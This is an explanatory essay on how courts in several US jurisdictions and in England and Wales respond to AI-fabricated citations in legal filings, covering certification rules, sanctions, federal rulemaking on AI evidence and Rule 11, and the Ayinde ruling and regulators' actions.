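The Tenth Circuit hears federal appeals from Colorado, Kansas, New Mexico, Oklahoma, Utah and Wyoming. It proposed its rule in September 2026 and took comments until 18 October, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026). It received only a few comments. The court adopted the rule on 20 November, effective 1 January 2027, and became the first federal appeals court with such a rule, according to the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ's *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026).

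The timetable followed the court's usual practice. For the previous year's rule changes, the Tenth Circuit (2025) invited comments for five weeks, promised final versions by 1 December and set 1 January as the start date. The AI rule will therefore take effect more than three months after the court proposed it. Florida took 18 days, but the Tenth Circuit gave filers a chance to object before the rule binds them.

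Under the Tenth Circuit's rule, lawyers and self-represented litigants must certify that a human has checked the filing. *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) describes the requirement as applying to filings that use AI. The person checking must confirm that every authority exists, that quotations and citations are accurate, and that the cited decisions support the argument. Unlike Florida's rule, it therefore expressly covers misattributed cases. РАПСИ adds that factual claims must have support in the case record and that nobody may file a paper for an improper purpose, such as delay.

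The court can sanction the lawyer who signed, the party that lawyer represents, or both. It can refuse to consider an argument, strike a document, dismiss the appeal or uphold the decision under appeal. It can also impose a fine, start disciplinary proceedings or order payment of the opponent's expenses, including legal fees. Refusing to consider an argument works even against a filer with no money, and it is milder than dismissing the appeal. But if the filer is a lawyer, the client loses the argument, even if real cases would have supported it.

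Connecticut's judges have adopted a similar duty for the state's courts, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. The duty extends to evidence that AI produced, whereas New York leaves evidence to separate rules. In April 2026, before the judges adopted the duty, *Conn. Court Rule Would Make Lawyers Verify All AI Citations* (Sawicki, 2026) reported a committee's proposal to let judges impose case-ending sanctions on lawyers and self-represented litigants who misuse generative AI.

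| | Florida | New York's model rule | Tenth Circuit | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filings covered | All | Those prepared with AI | Those prepared with AI | Those with output from generative AI |
| Main duty | Represent that authorities exist and are accurately cited | Review the paper and certify that it contains nothing invented | Certify that a human checked authorities, quotations and support for the argument | Independently verify citations, authorities and evidence |
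| Sanctions | Reprimand, contempt, striking, dismissal, costs, legal fees and others | Unspecified | Loss of an argument, striking, dismissal, fines, legal fees, discipline | Can include ending the case |
| Start | 15 June 2026 | From 1 June 2026, if a judge adopts it | 1 January 2027 | Adopted in 2026 |

### Are these rules redundant?

Nicole Black, a lawyer in Rochester, New York, who writes about legal technology, thinks courts do not need these rules. In *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule*, Black (2026) wrote that Florida's decision to spell out such an obvious duty "borders on absurd". She argues that lawyers miscited cases long before AI, and that reading a document and checking its accuracy before signing it is basic competence. She favors continuing to educate lawyers about AI and punishing careless ones under the existing professional conduct rules. Texas Lawbook had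 published a similar objection, which called the Fifth Circuit's proposal "largely redundant".

The courts concede much of this. New York's policy is based on the fact that the duties already exist. InternetUA reports that Chris Wolpert, the Tenth Circuit's clerk, said lawyers already had to check their papers, but the court kept seeing AI-assisted filings they had not checked. His answer does not settle the matter, because people who ignored one duty may ignore a second. It would be stronger if the new rules were easier to understand or enforce.

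Black's own history of the problem gives one reason to think they might be. Before AI, she writes, judges gave lawyers the benefit of the doubt and often dismissed bad citations as clerical mistakes. A duty that courts rarely enforced may have been less obvious in practice than she suggests. An explicit rule gives lawyers notice that judges will be less forgiving, although a few well-publicised sanctions could do the same.

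Uniformity is another argument for the rules, but it applies fully only in Florida, where the companion order removed competing requirements. In New York, one judge can adopt the model rule while another does not. The Tenth Circuit's rule is uniform for appeals in its six states, but federal trial courts there can keep their own requirements.

Another reply is that professional conduct rules do not bind self-represented litigants, so Black's remedy would not reach them. All four measures cover these litigants, at least where New York judges adopt the model. But courts could already punish them without a citation rule. Rashonna Moore, for example, represented herself in an employment dispute. In its *Order and Judgment*, the Tenth Circuit upheld the trial court's decision against her and, as an alternative ground, dismissed her appeal because she had misused generative AI. According to New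 York's model, parties who sign their own papers also already vouch for them under older rules.

The new rules therefore mostly clarify an existing duty for self-represented litigants. A person without legal training can understand and check that "the legal authorities exist", but not that a filing has "good grounds". Kaplow's argument for precise rules applies well here, provided that someone shows litigants the rule before they file.

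### What the signer believed

The new rules could also mean that judges don't have to decide a filer's state of mind. In *Cohen*, Michael Cohen's lawyer escaped sanctions because the judge believed he had honestly trusted someone else's research. Under a rule that requires only that the cited cases exist, his honesty would not affect whether he had broken the rule.

Florida's text comes closest to this. The signer vouches for good grounds only to the best of their "knowledge, information, and belief", but the new clause on authorities has no such qualification. Because both clauses are in the same rule, the natural reading is that a signer who makes an honest mistake about an authority has still made a false representation. The wording therefore appeals to people who want to reform Rule 11, and a federal proposal uses it as a model. State of mind can still affect the penalty. A judge may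 decide not to sanction an honest filer at all, and Florida's appeals courts might require proof of intent before allowing a severe sanction such as contempt.

New York's model also makes the signer certify that the brief contains no invented material, so a lawyer who carefully reviews a brief but misses an invented statute has still certified something false. But the duty falls on people who use AI, so it is arguable whether it covers a lawyer who signs a colleague's draft without knowing where it came from, as the K&L Gates lawyers did in *Lacey*. A judge who relies on the older rule against frivolous conduct must also apply that rule's own tests.

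Under the Tenth Circuit's new rule, the main question will be whether anyone checked the citations before filing. Kusmin Amarsingh, whom the court sanctioned in February 2026 under its earlier approach, explained that she had asked ChatGPT for a Tenth Circuit case to support an argument and had assumed that the answer was accurate. The Denver Gazette (2026) reported that the judges called her conduct "reckless" because she had not confirmed that the cases existed and supported her points. Under the new rule, the court would only need to find that she had certified a check that nobody made. A filer who checked badly could still argue that the certificate was true.

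Connecticut's duty applies to material that generative AI produced, so judges there may first have to establish that a filer used AI. Judges can skip that step under Florida's wording and under the duty that the Sixth Circuit applied in *Whiting*.

### Enforcement still comes afterwards

None of these rules prevents a filer from submitting a brief that cites an invented case. The filer can make the required representation anyway, and the false citation stays in the brief until an opponent or judge looks it up. The court must then decide whether to impose a sanction.

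Most of the penalties already existed too. Florida's justices listed sanctions because the local orders they were replacing had contained them, and said they did not mean to change courts' existing powers to punish breaches of the rules. The Tenth Circuit had already dismissed Moore's appeal and made Amarsingh pay. According to InternetUA, the court's September proposal added only two measures to those already available, refusing to consider an argument and striking a document.

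A clearer standard can still deter people by making punishment more likely once a court finds the false citation. Suppose checking a brief costs a lawyer $400 of time, courts catch 30% of briefs with invented cases, and judges impose a $2,000 fine on half of the lawyers caught. The expected fine is $300, so a lawyer who cares only about money skips the check. If a new rule leads judges to fine everyone caught, the expected fine rises to $600 and checking becomes worthwhile. Courts could get the same result under the old standard by catching 60% of the briefs with invented cases.

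The gain is smaller where judges already sanction most of the lawyers they catch. In Rodriguez's survey, which left out cases that ended in a warning, federal judges sanctioned lawyers under Rule 11 in 43 of 50 cases. At that rate, the expected fine in the example is already $516, and punishing every lawyer caught would add only $84. A certification rule therefore adds most where honest belief is still a defence, as in the Second Circuit, or where judges have been reluctant to punish carelessness.

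## Federal rulemaking: the AI evidence proposal and the call to amend Rule 11

Trial judges and appeals courts can add their own citation rules, but they cannot rewrite Rule 11. Only the judiciary's national rulemaking process, a Supreme Court decision or an act of Congress can give every federal court the same test of fault. In spring 2026 the committees that run the rulemaking process held back two drafts on AI-generated evidence and dropped hallucinated citations from the agenda for civil cases. A magistrate judge in Florida has since raised the subject again.

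### From suggestion to rule

Anyone can suggest a change to the federal rules. Five advisory committees, made up mainly of judges, lawyers and law professors, handle the rules for appeals, bankruptcy, civil cases, criminal cases and evidence. They report to the Standing Committee, which reports to the Judicial Conference, the federal judiciary's policymaking body.

| Step | Usual timing |
|---|---|
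| An advisory committee studies a suggestion and drafts a change | Often a year or more |
| The Standing Committee approves the draft for publication | Usually June |
| The public comments in writing and at hearings | Six months, from August to February |
| The advisory committee approves, revises or drops the draft | April or May |
| The Standing Committee approves the final text | June |
| The Judicial Conference approves it | September |
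| The Supreme Court adopts it and sends it to Congress | By 1 May of the next year |
| The change takes effect unless Congress blocks it | 1 December |

A simpler form for people who cannot afford appeal fees illustrates the normal pace of federal rulemaking. In April 2024, the committee on appeals recommended publishing the form, according to the Judicial Conference (2026). The Supreme Court approved it in April 2026, and it was due to take effect on 1 December 2026, 32 months after the committee's vote.

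Even popular changes can take much longer. The *Report of the Advisory Committee on Civil Rules* (Vance, 2026) describes an amendment that would let plaintiffs drop one claim without dropping the whole case. A subcommittee began work on it in March 2022, and all 28 written comments supported it. The amendment cannot take effect before December 2027.

The advisory committee's final vote usually decides whether a rule change is adopted. *Judiciary Panel Backs Legal Finance Project, Subpoena Rules* (Overley, 2026) calls the later approvals "typically formalities", because the committees consult the bodies above them as they go. One exception came in March 2026, when the committees withdrew an amendment on amicus briefs, which outsiders file to advise a court, after it had reached the Supreme Court. The Judicial Conference's executive committee feared that one of the amendment's disclosure requirements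 would discourage people from contributing to the groups that file these briefs. By then someone had also noticed an ambiguity and a wrong cross-reference.

### Two drafts on AI evidence

The two evidence drafts would not have applied to the brief in *Mata*, because a hallucinated citation is a fault in a legal argument, not in the evidence a judge or jury uses to find the facts. A judge can check a citation by looking up the case, but no database shows whether a recording is genuine or a program's conclusion is sound.

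Expert witnesses who rely on an AI tool must already show that it is reliable, so the difficulty arises when there is no expert. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) reproduces an example from Vanderbilt law professor Jeffrey Bellin: no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant committed the crime.

Proposed Rule 707 would have applied the test for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert. For example, an insurer that wanted to use a program's estimate of a car's speed would have had to show that the program had enough data, used reliable methods and applied them reliably to the crash in question.

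The Judicial Conference's *Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules* (2025) put the draft out for comment in August 2025, with a deadline of 16 February 2026. The evidence committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman, said that "we don't know whether this should be ultimately approved", according to Bloomberg Law's *Judiciary to Get Public Feedback on Draft AI Evidence Rule*. Some members voted to publish the draft because they wanted feedback, not necessarily because they supported that version.

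Most of the feedback on the draft was critical. Baker Botts' *Federal Evidence Rulemaking on AI Hits Pause* (2026) reports more than 70 written comments. Five witnesses testified on 15 January, and Bloomberg Law's *Draft Courts Rule on AI-Created Evidence Draws Lawyers’ Scrutiny* (2026) described the lawyers as sceptical. A second hearing two weeks later brought the most extensive opposition so far. In *Attacks Haven't Killed Judiciary's AI Rule, May Strengthen It*, however, Overley (2026) thought the criticism was constructive enough to improve the draft's chances.

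The Justice Department argued that existing rules cover AI evidence. In a letter quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, it warned that the draft was "likely to create problems where few problems currently exist". Some civil and criminal litigators disagreed, saying that judges were already accepting AI evidence at face value.

A more damaging objection was that the draft might backfire. *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), from the Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market legal group, supported the goal but argued that the text would let in more unreliable testimony. This could happen if parties read the rule as permission to leave out the expert. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from LCJ, a coalition of large law firms and corporations, raised the related problem that without an expert, an opponent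 has no one to cross-examine about a program's weaknesses.

The committee was also drafting Rule 901(c), a rule about deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images made with AI. At present, a party who offers a recording needs only enough evidence for a jury to find it genuine, such as a witness who recognises the voice. Under the draft, an opponent could challenge the recording by presenting initial evidence that AI had fabricated it. The party offering it would then have to persuade the judge that it was more likely genuine than not.

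On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to send Rule 707 forward and not to publish Rule 901(c), which it had studied over six meetings. *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (Overley, 2026) reported that the committee was still reviewing a survey of nearly 1,000 judges. According to Baker Botts, fifteen of the judges who responded had encountered deepfake issues, and a majority favoured a rule. The low number of encounters makes waiting easier to justify, but it is a poor measure of the danger because a judge fooled by a deepfake would not have reported it.

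The rulemaking calendar lengthens delays. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated that Rule 707 was more than three years from taking effect in any form. If the committee needs another round of comment, it normally cannot begin one before August 2027, so the rule could take effect in December 2029 at the earliest.

The committee arranged a symposium for October 2026 to ask whether either draft was necessary and, if so, how to write it. LexVisio's *federal rules committee still reviewing ai expert witnesses* (2026) gave the date as 15 October. The project has slowed since the spring. Both drafts formally remained under consideration in September, but Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the work. It mentions concerns about the burden on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and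 the difficulty of defining AI.

### Barksdale's suggestion for Rule 11

On 29 May 2026, the day after Florida's justices adopted their citation rule, a federal magistrate judge in Jacksonville asked the civil rules committee to consider a similar rule. *Rules Suggestion* (Barksdale, 2026) proposes that everyone who presents a paper to a federal court should certify that "the legal authorities exist and are accurately cited".

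Patricia Barksdale wanted to prevent more standing orders from judges who see a gap in Rule 11, and gave an example from her own district. The Law Reporters' *US Judge Urges Nationwide Rule to Curb Fake AI-generated Case Citations* (2026) describes the May order, which required filers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that they had carefully reviewed its output.

Barksdale's wording matches Florida's, but it would have a different effect because it would join a list in Rule 11 that covers only what the signer believes after a reasonable inquiry. Florida's clause has no exception for honest mistakes. Under Barksdale's version, a lawyer who mistyped a page number after checking it would not breach the rule, which is an improvement on Florida's text, but a lawyer who never opened the case could not claim to have made a reasonable inquiry.

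The new clause would not remove the Second Circuit's bad-faith test, though, because it would leave the committee's note on show-cause orders unchanged. Even under that clause, Michael Cohen's lawyer would probably have avoided a sanction.

The amendment also would not cancel existing standing orders. Florida's justices needed a separate order to do that, and federal judges who want disclosure of AI use could keep requiring it. Other judges see no need for such orders. According to Baker Botts, Judge Leonie Brinkema said in June that the federal court in Alexandria, Virginia, planned none, but that lawyers who "ghost cite" cases should expect sanctions.

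The Judicial Conference recorded that the civil rules committee removed proposals about AI "hallucinations" from its agenda on 14 April. Barksdale emailed her suggestion 45 days later. It was number 21 among the year's suggestions on the civil rules, and the numbering had reached 49 by November. The Law Reporters expected the committee to consider her suggestion at its next meeting, due on 21 October. U.S. Courts lists the suggestion and the agenda book for that meeting, but no decision.

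*Proposed Rules Amendments Published for Public Comment Until Feb. 15, 2027* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Louisiana, does not list an amendment to Rule 11. Even if the committee took up her suggestion in October, an amendment could not normally take effect before December 2029, six and a half years after the sanctions in *Mata*.

### Rodriguez's four amendments

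Rodriguez would change much more of Rule 11. His proposals draw on deterrence theory, the idea that a penalty works best when it is certain, severe and swift.

Rodriguez would first have the committee define a reasonable inquiry for AI output. Lawyers would have to take reasonable steps to confirm that every authority exists and supports the point it is cited for, and review AI-generated arguments for logic, clarity and merit. This would tell lawyers in advance what judges expect, which the present wording does not. But Rodriguez would also forbid lawyers to delegate the duty, even to another lawyer. Suppose a brief has 30 citations and each takes ten minutes to check. Checking them all takes five hours and costs $2,000 at $400 an hour. If three lawyers sign the brief and each must repeat the work, the client pays $6,000. A better rule would let one named lawyer do the checking while the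 firm remained responsible. It should also cover all citations, as the Sixth Circuit's duty in *Whiting* does.

His second amendment would end the circuit split by applying the objective test whenever a judge starts the sanctions process. But it would cover every kind of Rule 11 violation, so it would revive the Second Circuit's worry that lawyers would hold back legitimate arguments. The committee could avoid most of this risk by limiting the change to nonexistent authorities and quotations.

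Rodriguez would also abolish the 21-day withdrawal period for AI hallucinations. He imagines a lawyer, Hal, who files invented cases, withdraws them when his opponent Hillary objects, and then does the same in his next brief. Hillary must give him another 21 days if she wants her costs, although professional conduct rules may require her to report him. Courts have made her position harder; in *Elizondo v. City of Laredo* (2025), a Texas federal judge told the parties that they were expected to alert the court to such errors.

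Hal's second brief is a good reason to deny him a second withdrawal period, but a weaker reason to deny him the first. The period gives a lawyer a strong incentive to remove an invented case quickly, before the judge relies on it. Without the period, Hillary might draft an expensive motion when a phone call would have been enough. The committee could instead let opponents tell the judge at once and still treat a prompt correction as grounds for leniency.

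The fourth proposed amendment would let judges award the opponent's expenses when they start sanctions proceedings themselves, so that a party who exposes an invented case can be compensated. In *Ferris v. Amazon* (2025), a Mississippi judge described the underlying problem as a "creation-response imbalance", in which a litigant can produce a fake brief with one click but the opponent and the court must check it line by line. In a 2005 survey, 55% of federal trial judges thought Rule 11 should compensate opponents as well as deter misconduct.

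Compensation could also encourage overspending. In a Puerto Rico football case, a court approved 252.81 hours of opposing lawyers' work connected with filings that contained fictitious citations. At $400 an hour, that would be just over $101,000. Judges would need to limit awards to the time a competent lawyer would reasonably have spent. Compensation is still the most useful of the four proposals, alongside a narrow version of the objective test, because it rewards the people best placed to find invented cases and so could raise the chance of detection as well as the size of the penalty.

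### Checking citations at filing

All four amendments would still apply only after a false citation had reached the court. Courts could detect a false citation when the brief arrives if they required filers to attach a copy of every cited case, which National Law Review favours, or to link each citation to the opinion in a database.

Copies of cited cases help a judge check quotations, but they are bulky and a chatbot can fake them, as *Mata* showed. A link to an independent database is harder to fake, and software can compare the case name in the brief with the name on the linked page. But many databases charge for access, and neither method catches a real case that does not support the argument.

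Automatic rejection would be risky because no database is complete. If a database were missing a random 2% of real decisions and a typical brief cited 30 cases, about 45% of honest briefs would cite at least one case the system could not find. Rejecting them on the last day of a filing period could make people lose their cases. Courts would probably also have to amend the rule that stops clerks from refusing papers because of their form.

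A system that only flagged missing cases would be much more practical. In 100 such briefs, someone would have to look up about 60 real citations by hand, plus any invented ones, instead of all 3,000. The judge or clerk could then ask the filer for a copy of any case still missing. This would catch most invented cases before they influenced a decision, whether or not the filer had read the rules.

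An amendment now open for comment could make such a system more useful. According to the Judicial Conference, it would presumptively let people without lawyers file electronically in federal civil cases, subject to reasonable conditions. Many of them now file on paper, which software cannot check until someone scans it.

### Failure or filter?

The process screened Rule 707 reasonably well. Its drafters published it to find out whether it was a good idea, and critics identified a way it could make evidence less reliable. A large number of complaints does not necessarily block a proposal. In April 2026 the civil rules committee approved a change to the delivery of subpoenas despite scores of critical comments, many of them organised by an association of process servers.

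The case for Rule 901(c) is harder to assess. Waiting does little harm if deepfakes are rare in court, but a lot if judges are failing to notice them. The survey results are consistent with both possibilities. The committee would learn more from testing judges on a mix of real and fake recordings than from another round of comments.

Delaying changes to Rule 11 is harder to defend, because judges have disagreed about the test of fault since long before ChatGPT. Local rules already require citations to be checked, so the lack of a federal certification requirement has done limited harm. But local rules cannot set a single national test of fault or change when Rule 11 allows fee awards, and these are the parts of the problem that the civil rules committee is best placed to fix.

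## England and Wales: the Ayinde ruling and the regulators' response

Senior judges in England and Wales, which share a court system, can spell out lawyers' duties without amending any rule. The High Court did this for AI in *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), decided on 6 June together with *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank*. Other judges had referred both cases only four weeks earlier. The court left most of the punishment to the lawyers' regulators, who take much longer to act.

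The legal profession has two main branches. Solicitors advise clients and run their cases, and the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) regulates them. Barristers specialise in drafting legal arguments and presenting them in court, and the Bar Standards Board regulates them. The Law Society represents solicitors, and the Bar Council represents barristers.

### What the lawyers filed

Frederick Ayinde challenged Haringey council's failure to house him while it reviewed whether he had a priority need. Haringey Law Centre, a charity, ran his case and hired Sarah Forey, a barrister still in her practical training, to draft the legal grounds. Five of the cases she cited did not exist. English judgments have a reference giving the year, the court and a number, which anyone can look up free on the National Archives website. The reference she gave for one invented case, *El Gendi*, belongs to a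 dispute about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the Housing Act required the council to provide accommodation during a review, although the Act only allows it to.

The council's solicitor wrote on 4 February 2025 that he could not find the five cases. The law centre asked Forey for copies several times but never got them. A month later it sent the council a reply she had drafted, in which she called the problem "cosmetic errors" and refused to explain it. The council then applied for a wasted costs order, which makes lawyers pay the costs caused by their own misconduct.

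Mr Justice Ritchie heard the application on 3 April, and his ruling appears in the High Court's *R (Ayinde) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025). Forey told him that she kept a list of cases, along with copies in a box, and had dragged the *El Gendi* reference from the list. He rejected this because the case does not exist, so she could not have photocopied it. He found that she had included the cases without caring whether they were real, but he could not tell whether she had used AI. He ordered her and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each.

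Forey's account later changed. She denied keeping paper copies and said that her list came from electronic sources and that she had deleted it on a senior colleague's advice. The evening before the second hearing, she added that she might have relied on AI summaries in ordinary search results without realising what they were. She still denied using AI tools for legal research.

In the other case, Hamad Al-Haroun was claiming £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank and a related company. He and his solicitor, Abid Hussain, put 45 citations before the court in a dispute over a deadline. Eighteen of the cases did not exist. Many of the real ones did not contain the words quoted from them or did not support the argument. One invented decision was attributed to Mrs Justice Dias, who was dealing with the application. Hussain admitted copying his client's research without checking it, and Al-Haroun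 admitted using public AI tools.

The High Court held that lawyers must check AI research against authoritative sources even if someone else did the research. A duty to check only one's own AI output might not have applied to either lawyer, since neither admitted asking a chatbot for a case.

### The Hamid jurisdiction

The court called the lawyers before it under the *Hamid* jurisdiction, its inherent power to regulate its own procedures and enforce lawyers' duties to it. The name comes from a 2012 immigration case. A judge who suspects a breach refers the papers to a colleague assigned to such cases, who can send them to a Divisional Court of at least two judges.

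Ritchie and Dias both made their referrals on 9 May 2025. Three days later the assigned judge sent the cases to Dame Victoria Sharp, president of the division. Her order in the High Court's *Alharoun v Qatar National Bank* (2025) listed them for a hearing on 23 May. She and Mr Justice Johnson gave judgment two weeks later.

At a *Hamid* hearing, the court can consider the conduct of people other than the one who signed the document. Forey said that nobody had supervised her or checked her written work, so the court invited her chambers, the group of barristers she practised with, to attend. Its director disputed her account by email after the hearing. The judges warned that in future hearings they would ask whether heads of chambers and managing partners had made sure that their lawyers understood their duties. This warning gives the people with most control over junior lawyers a reason to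 supervise them, much as Shavell's vicarious liability does.

The procedure also helped to clear the law centre's paralegal, whom the judges found blameless. Ritchie had assumed that she wrote the "cosmetic errors" reply because her name was on it. Ayinde later gave up his right to keep communications with his lawyers confidential, and the emails showed that she had passed on Forey's draft on her supervisor's instructions.

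### From public criticism to the police

The judgment sets out the court's powers roughly in order of severity.

| Response | When it is appropriate |
|---|---|
| Public criticism | On its own, only in exceptional circumstances |
| Wasted costs order | The lawyer acted improperly, unreasonably or negligently, this cost a party money, and an order is just |
| Striking out the case | The judgment gives no general test, but cites an appeal in which invented cases were never withdrawn or explained |
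| Referral to the regulator | Likely whenever a lawyer puts false citations before the court |
| Contempt proceedings, with up to two years in prison | The lawyer knew the material was false or did not honestly believe it was true |
| Referral to the police | There are reasonable grounds to suspect a serious crime, such as deliberately using false material to interfere with justice |

When choosing a sanction, judges consider how the false material reached the court, the burden it placed on the other side and the court, and how it affected the case. They also consider whether the lawyer gave an immediate, full and truthful explanation and tried to limit the damage.

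Negligence is enough for a wasted costs order throughout England and Wales, whereas US appeals courts disagree about how much fault a judge must find. Contempt is much harder to establish because the court must be sure of what the person believed. In *Olsen v Finansiel Stabilitet* (2025), two people without a lawyer relied on a summary of a non-existent Court of Appeal decision. The judge decided "somewhat reluctantly" not to summon them for contempt, because a judge was unlikely to be sure they knew it was fake.

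Police referrals should be extremely rare. The judgment mentions one case, which did not involve AI, in which a barrister was jailed for 12 months for getting someone else to put a fake authority before a court. He was disbarred in 2008.

### What the court did to each lawyer

The judges could see only two explanations for Forey's citations. She had either included fake cases deliberately or used AI and lied about it in a signed statement. Either would be contempt, but the judges decided not to start proceedings. The facts were too disputed for a summary hearing, and such a hearing could not examine the people who had trained and supervised her. She was also very junior, in difficult circumstances, and already facing public criticism and her regulator.

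They added that their main concern was to make lawyers understand the consequences of unchecked AI research, and that their leniency was not a precedent. Lawyers might still reasonably infer that they could avoid contempt proceedings, since the court thought contempt likely on either explanation and did not pursue it. Much of the deterrent effect therefore depended on what the Bar Standards Board did next. The court asked the board to examine how the false cases came to be filed, whether Forey had told the truth, whether anyone could recover her deleted list, and how her chambers had supervised her.

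The law centre's chief executive, Victor Amadigwe, was referred to the SRA over his weak response to the council's letters and his choice of Forey for the work. Nobody suspected him of deceiving the court. Nobody suspected Hussain of it either, because a fake decision attributed to the judge who would read it would not have fooled her. Hussain had reported himself to the SRA, and his barrister argued that no further action was needed, but the court made its own referral.

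The court thus referred both an evasive barrister and an apologetic solicitor to their regulators. American judges often impose a smaller fine, or none, on lawyers who are candid. The English court left it mostly to the regulators to decide how much candour should count. They can investigate more thoroughly than a court but take longer to reach a result.

### Guidance that had not been enough

English lawyers had received several warnings. The Bar Standards Board wrote about *Mata* in a blog post in October 2023, and the SRA described hallucinations in a report the next month. Judges received guidance in December 2023. In January 2024, the Bar Council advised barristers not to take a chatbot's output on trust, and warned that even accidentally misleading a court could lead to disciplinary proceedings.

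The High Court concluded that publishing such guidance "on its own is insufficient". It called for "practical and effective measures" from regulators and from the people who run chambers and law firms. It sent the judgment to the Bar Council, the Law Society and the Council of the Inns of Court, which represents the bodies that admit barristers, and invited them to consider urgently what else to do.

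The two cases show why more warnings of the same kind might not work, although they cannot show how many lawyers the guidance had already helped. Forey said she already knew that AI was unreliable, and Hussain's mistake was to trust his client. The law centre had never checked the citations of the barristers it hired. After the hearing before Ritchie, Amadigwe told his staff to check all of them. Such checks would probably have prevented the problem whether or not anyone had read about chatbots.

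### What the regulators did

The SRA issued a warning notice, *Misuse of AI* (2026), on 17 August 2026, more than 14 months after the Ayinde judgment. It covers every firm and individual the SRA regulates. A warning notice is stronger than ordinary advice because the SRA takes it into account when using its regulatory powers, so a solicitor who disregards one will find it harder to plead ignorance.

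The regulator received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *SRA issues warning notice on use of AI* (2026). Several investigations into false citations, poor supervision and breaches of confidentiality were continuing. Some of the reports may reflect greater openness rather than more misuse, because Ritchie had written that the lawyers in *Ayinde* should have reported themselves.

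Some lawyers did report themselves. The Law Society of Ireland's *Solicitors under probe after false citations* (2026) says a tribunal found that two immigration solicitors had presented false citations. One of them, Tahir Mohammed, had reported himself to the SRA and admitted putting emails about Home Office decisions into ChatGPT to "improve" them. In May 2026 Pinsent Masons, a global law firm, reported that it had twice misled a court by relying on search results from an internal AI system. The SRA is making enquiries about three of the firm's solicitors, from a junior lawyer to a partner, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Pinsents’ botched AI use sparks dependency alarm* (2026).

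The first decision on AI hallucinations from the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal, which hears the SRA's most serious cases, arose from a lawyer's defence before the tribunal rather than from a court's referral. Rose (2026), in *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT*, describes the case of Abhishek Kumar, a foreign lawyer registered with the SRA. He was already before the tribunal because he had been convicted of employing a client who had no right to work. He used AI to draft his defence, and the SRA's barrister found false quotations and citations in it. Kumar admitted this use of AI in a reply, but he had drafted the reply with AI too, and it contained more false material.

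He argued that *Ayinde* did not directly apply to him because he was not a solicitor, and that he lacked the expertise to check what the AI produced. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It also held that citing two cases for points they did not support broke the rule against submissions that are not properly arguable. The professional rules can therefore cover misattributed cases, while American citation rules often leave it unclear whether they do.

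The tribunal struck Kumar off on 25 August 2026. *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026) reports that the SRA had not alleged dishonesty, but that the tribunal would have imposed the same penalty for the AI misconduct alone. Kumar repeated his mistake after the SRA had pointed it out, so the penalty is weak evidence of how the tribunal would treat a solicitor who makes one mistake and corrects it.

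### The Civil Justice Council's review

The Civil Justice Council, a statutory body that advises on the civil courts, also agreed in January 2025 to set up a working group to consider whether the courts needed new rules on lawyers' use of AI in court documents. Its members included representatives of the Bar Council and the Law Society. The Council published an interim report on 17 February 2026, and the consultation ran until 14 April, according to its *Use of AI in preparing court documents*.

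The Civil Justice Council's working group considered making lawyers declare any use of AI, but its *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026) proposed declarations only where AI had helped to generate evidence. The proposal exempted tools for transcription and spell checking. A lawyer would not have to declare AI help with a legal argument as long as the document named the lawyer who took professional responsibility for it.

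The responses, published in July, raised the concern that AI could "reshape, embellish or otherwise influence evidence", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Civil Justice Council calls for new practice direction on AI use*. A declaration is more useful for witness evidence than for citations, because nobody can look up what a witness remembered before a chatbot reworded the statement.

The final report, published in October 2026, made 15 recommendations. Witnesses giving evidence about facts would declare that no AI tool had "generated or influenced" the substance of their statements. Experts could use AI that way, but would have to disclose enough detail for the other side to test their evidence. The working group rejected a general duty on lawyers to declare AI use and a duty to name their tools. "Influenced" may be hard to apply, for example when an AI summary of old emails has jogged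 a witness's memory.

For citations, the report mostly keeps the existing system. Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026) explains that regulation should start with lawyers and their regulators, and that the working group urged those regulators to consider joint guidance and suitable training. A new practice direction, an official supplement to the court rules, would bring together the duties to verify AI output and the sanctions for misusing it. The committee in charge of the civil rules still has to draft it. The review took 21 months, and on citations the practice direction would largely restate what the High Court had said in four weeks. The new duties for witnesses and experts, which *Ayinde* did not create, better justify the wait.

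### People without lawyers

The review covered only legal representatives, but respondents to the consultation also asked for guidance for litigants who represent themselves. The final report recommends that the council and the rule committee consider such guidance "as a matter of urgency". Sir Colin Birss, who chaired the working group and will be the next head of civil justice, has separately suggested a strict page limit for litigants' outlines of their cases. Legal Futures reports that he thinks this would help judges cope with claims drafted by AI. A limit would reduce the number of citations to check but would not make them more accurate.

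*Harber v HMRC*, a 2023 tax appeal, shows how much simple guidance could do. Mrs Harber represented herself and gave the tribunal nine decisions that did not exist. When the tribunal questioned them, she asked how it could know that the tax authority's cases were real. She had never heard of the free websites that publish judgments. In a later tax case, the tribunal advised litigants to ask an AI tool not to answer if it was unsure. The High Court doubted that this would help much, and insisted that users check the output against an authoritative source.

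Judges can also make a limited civil restraint order, which stops a litigant from making further applications in a case without a judge's permission. A High Court judge made one in a later case after repeated hopeless applications and false citations, according to CMS's *Taiwo v Homelets of Bath Ltd*. The judge also warned that any lawyer connected with such material, paid or not, risked a referral or contempt.

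### Was referral fast enough to deter?

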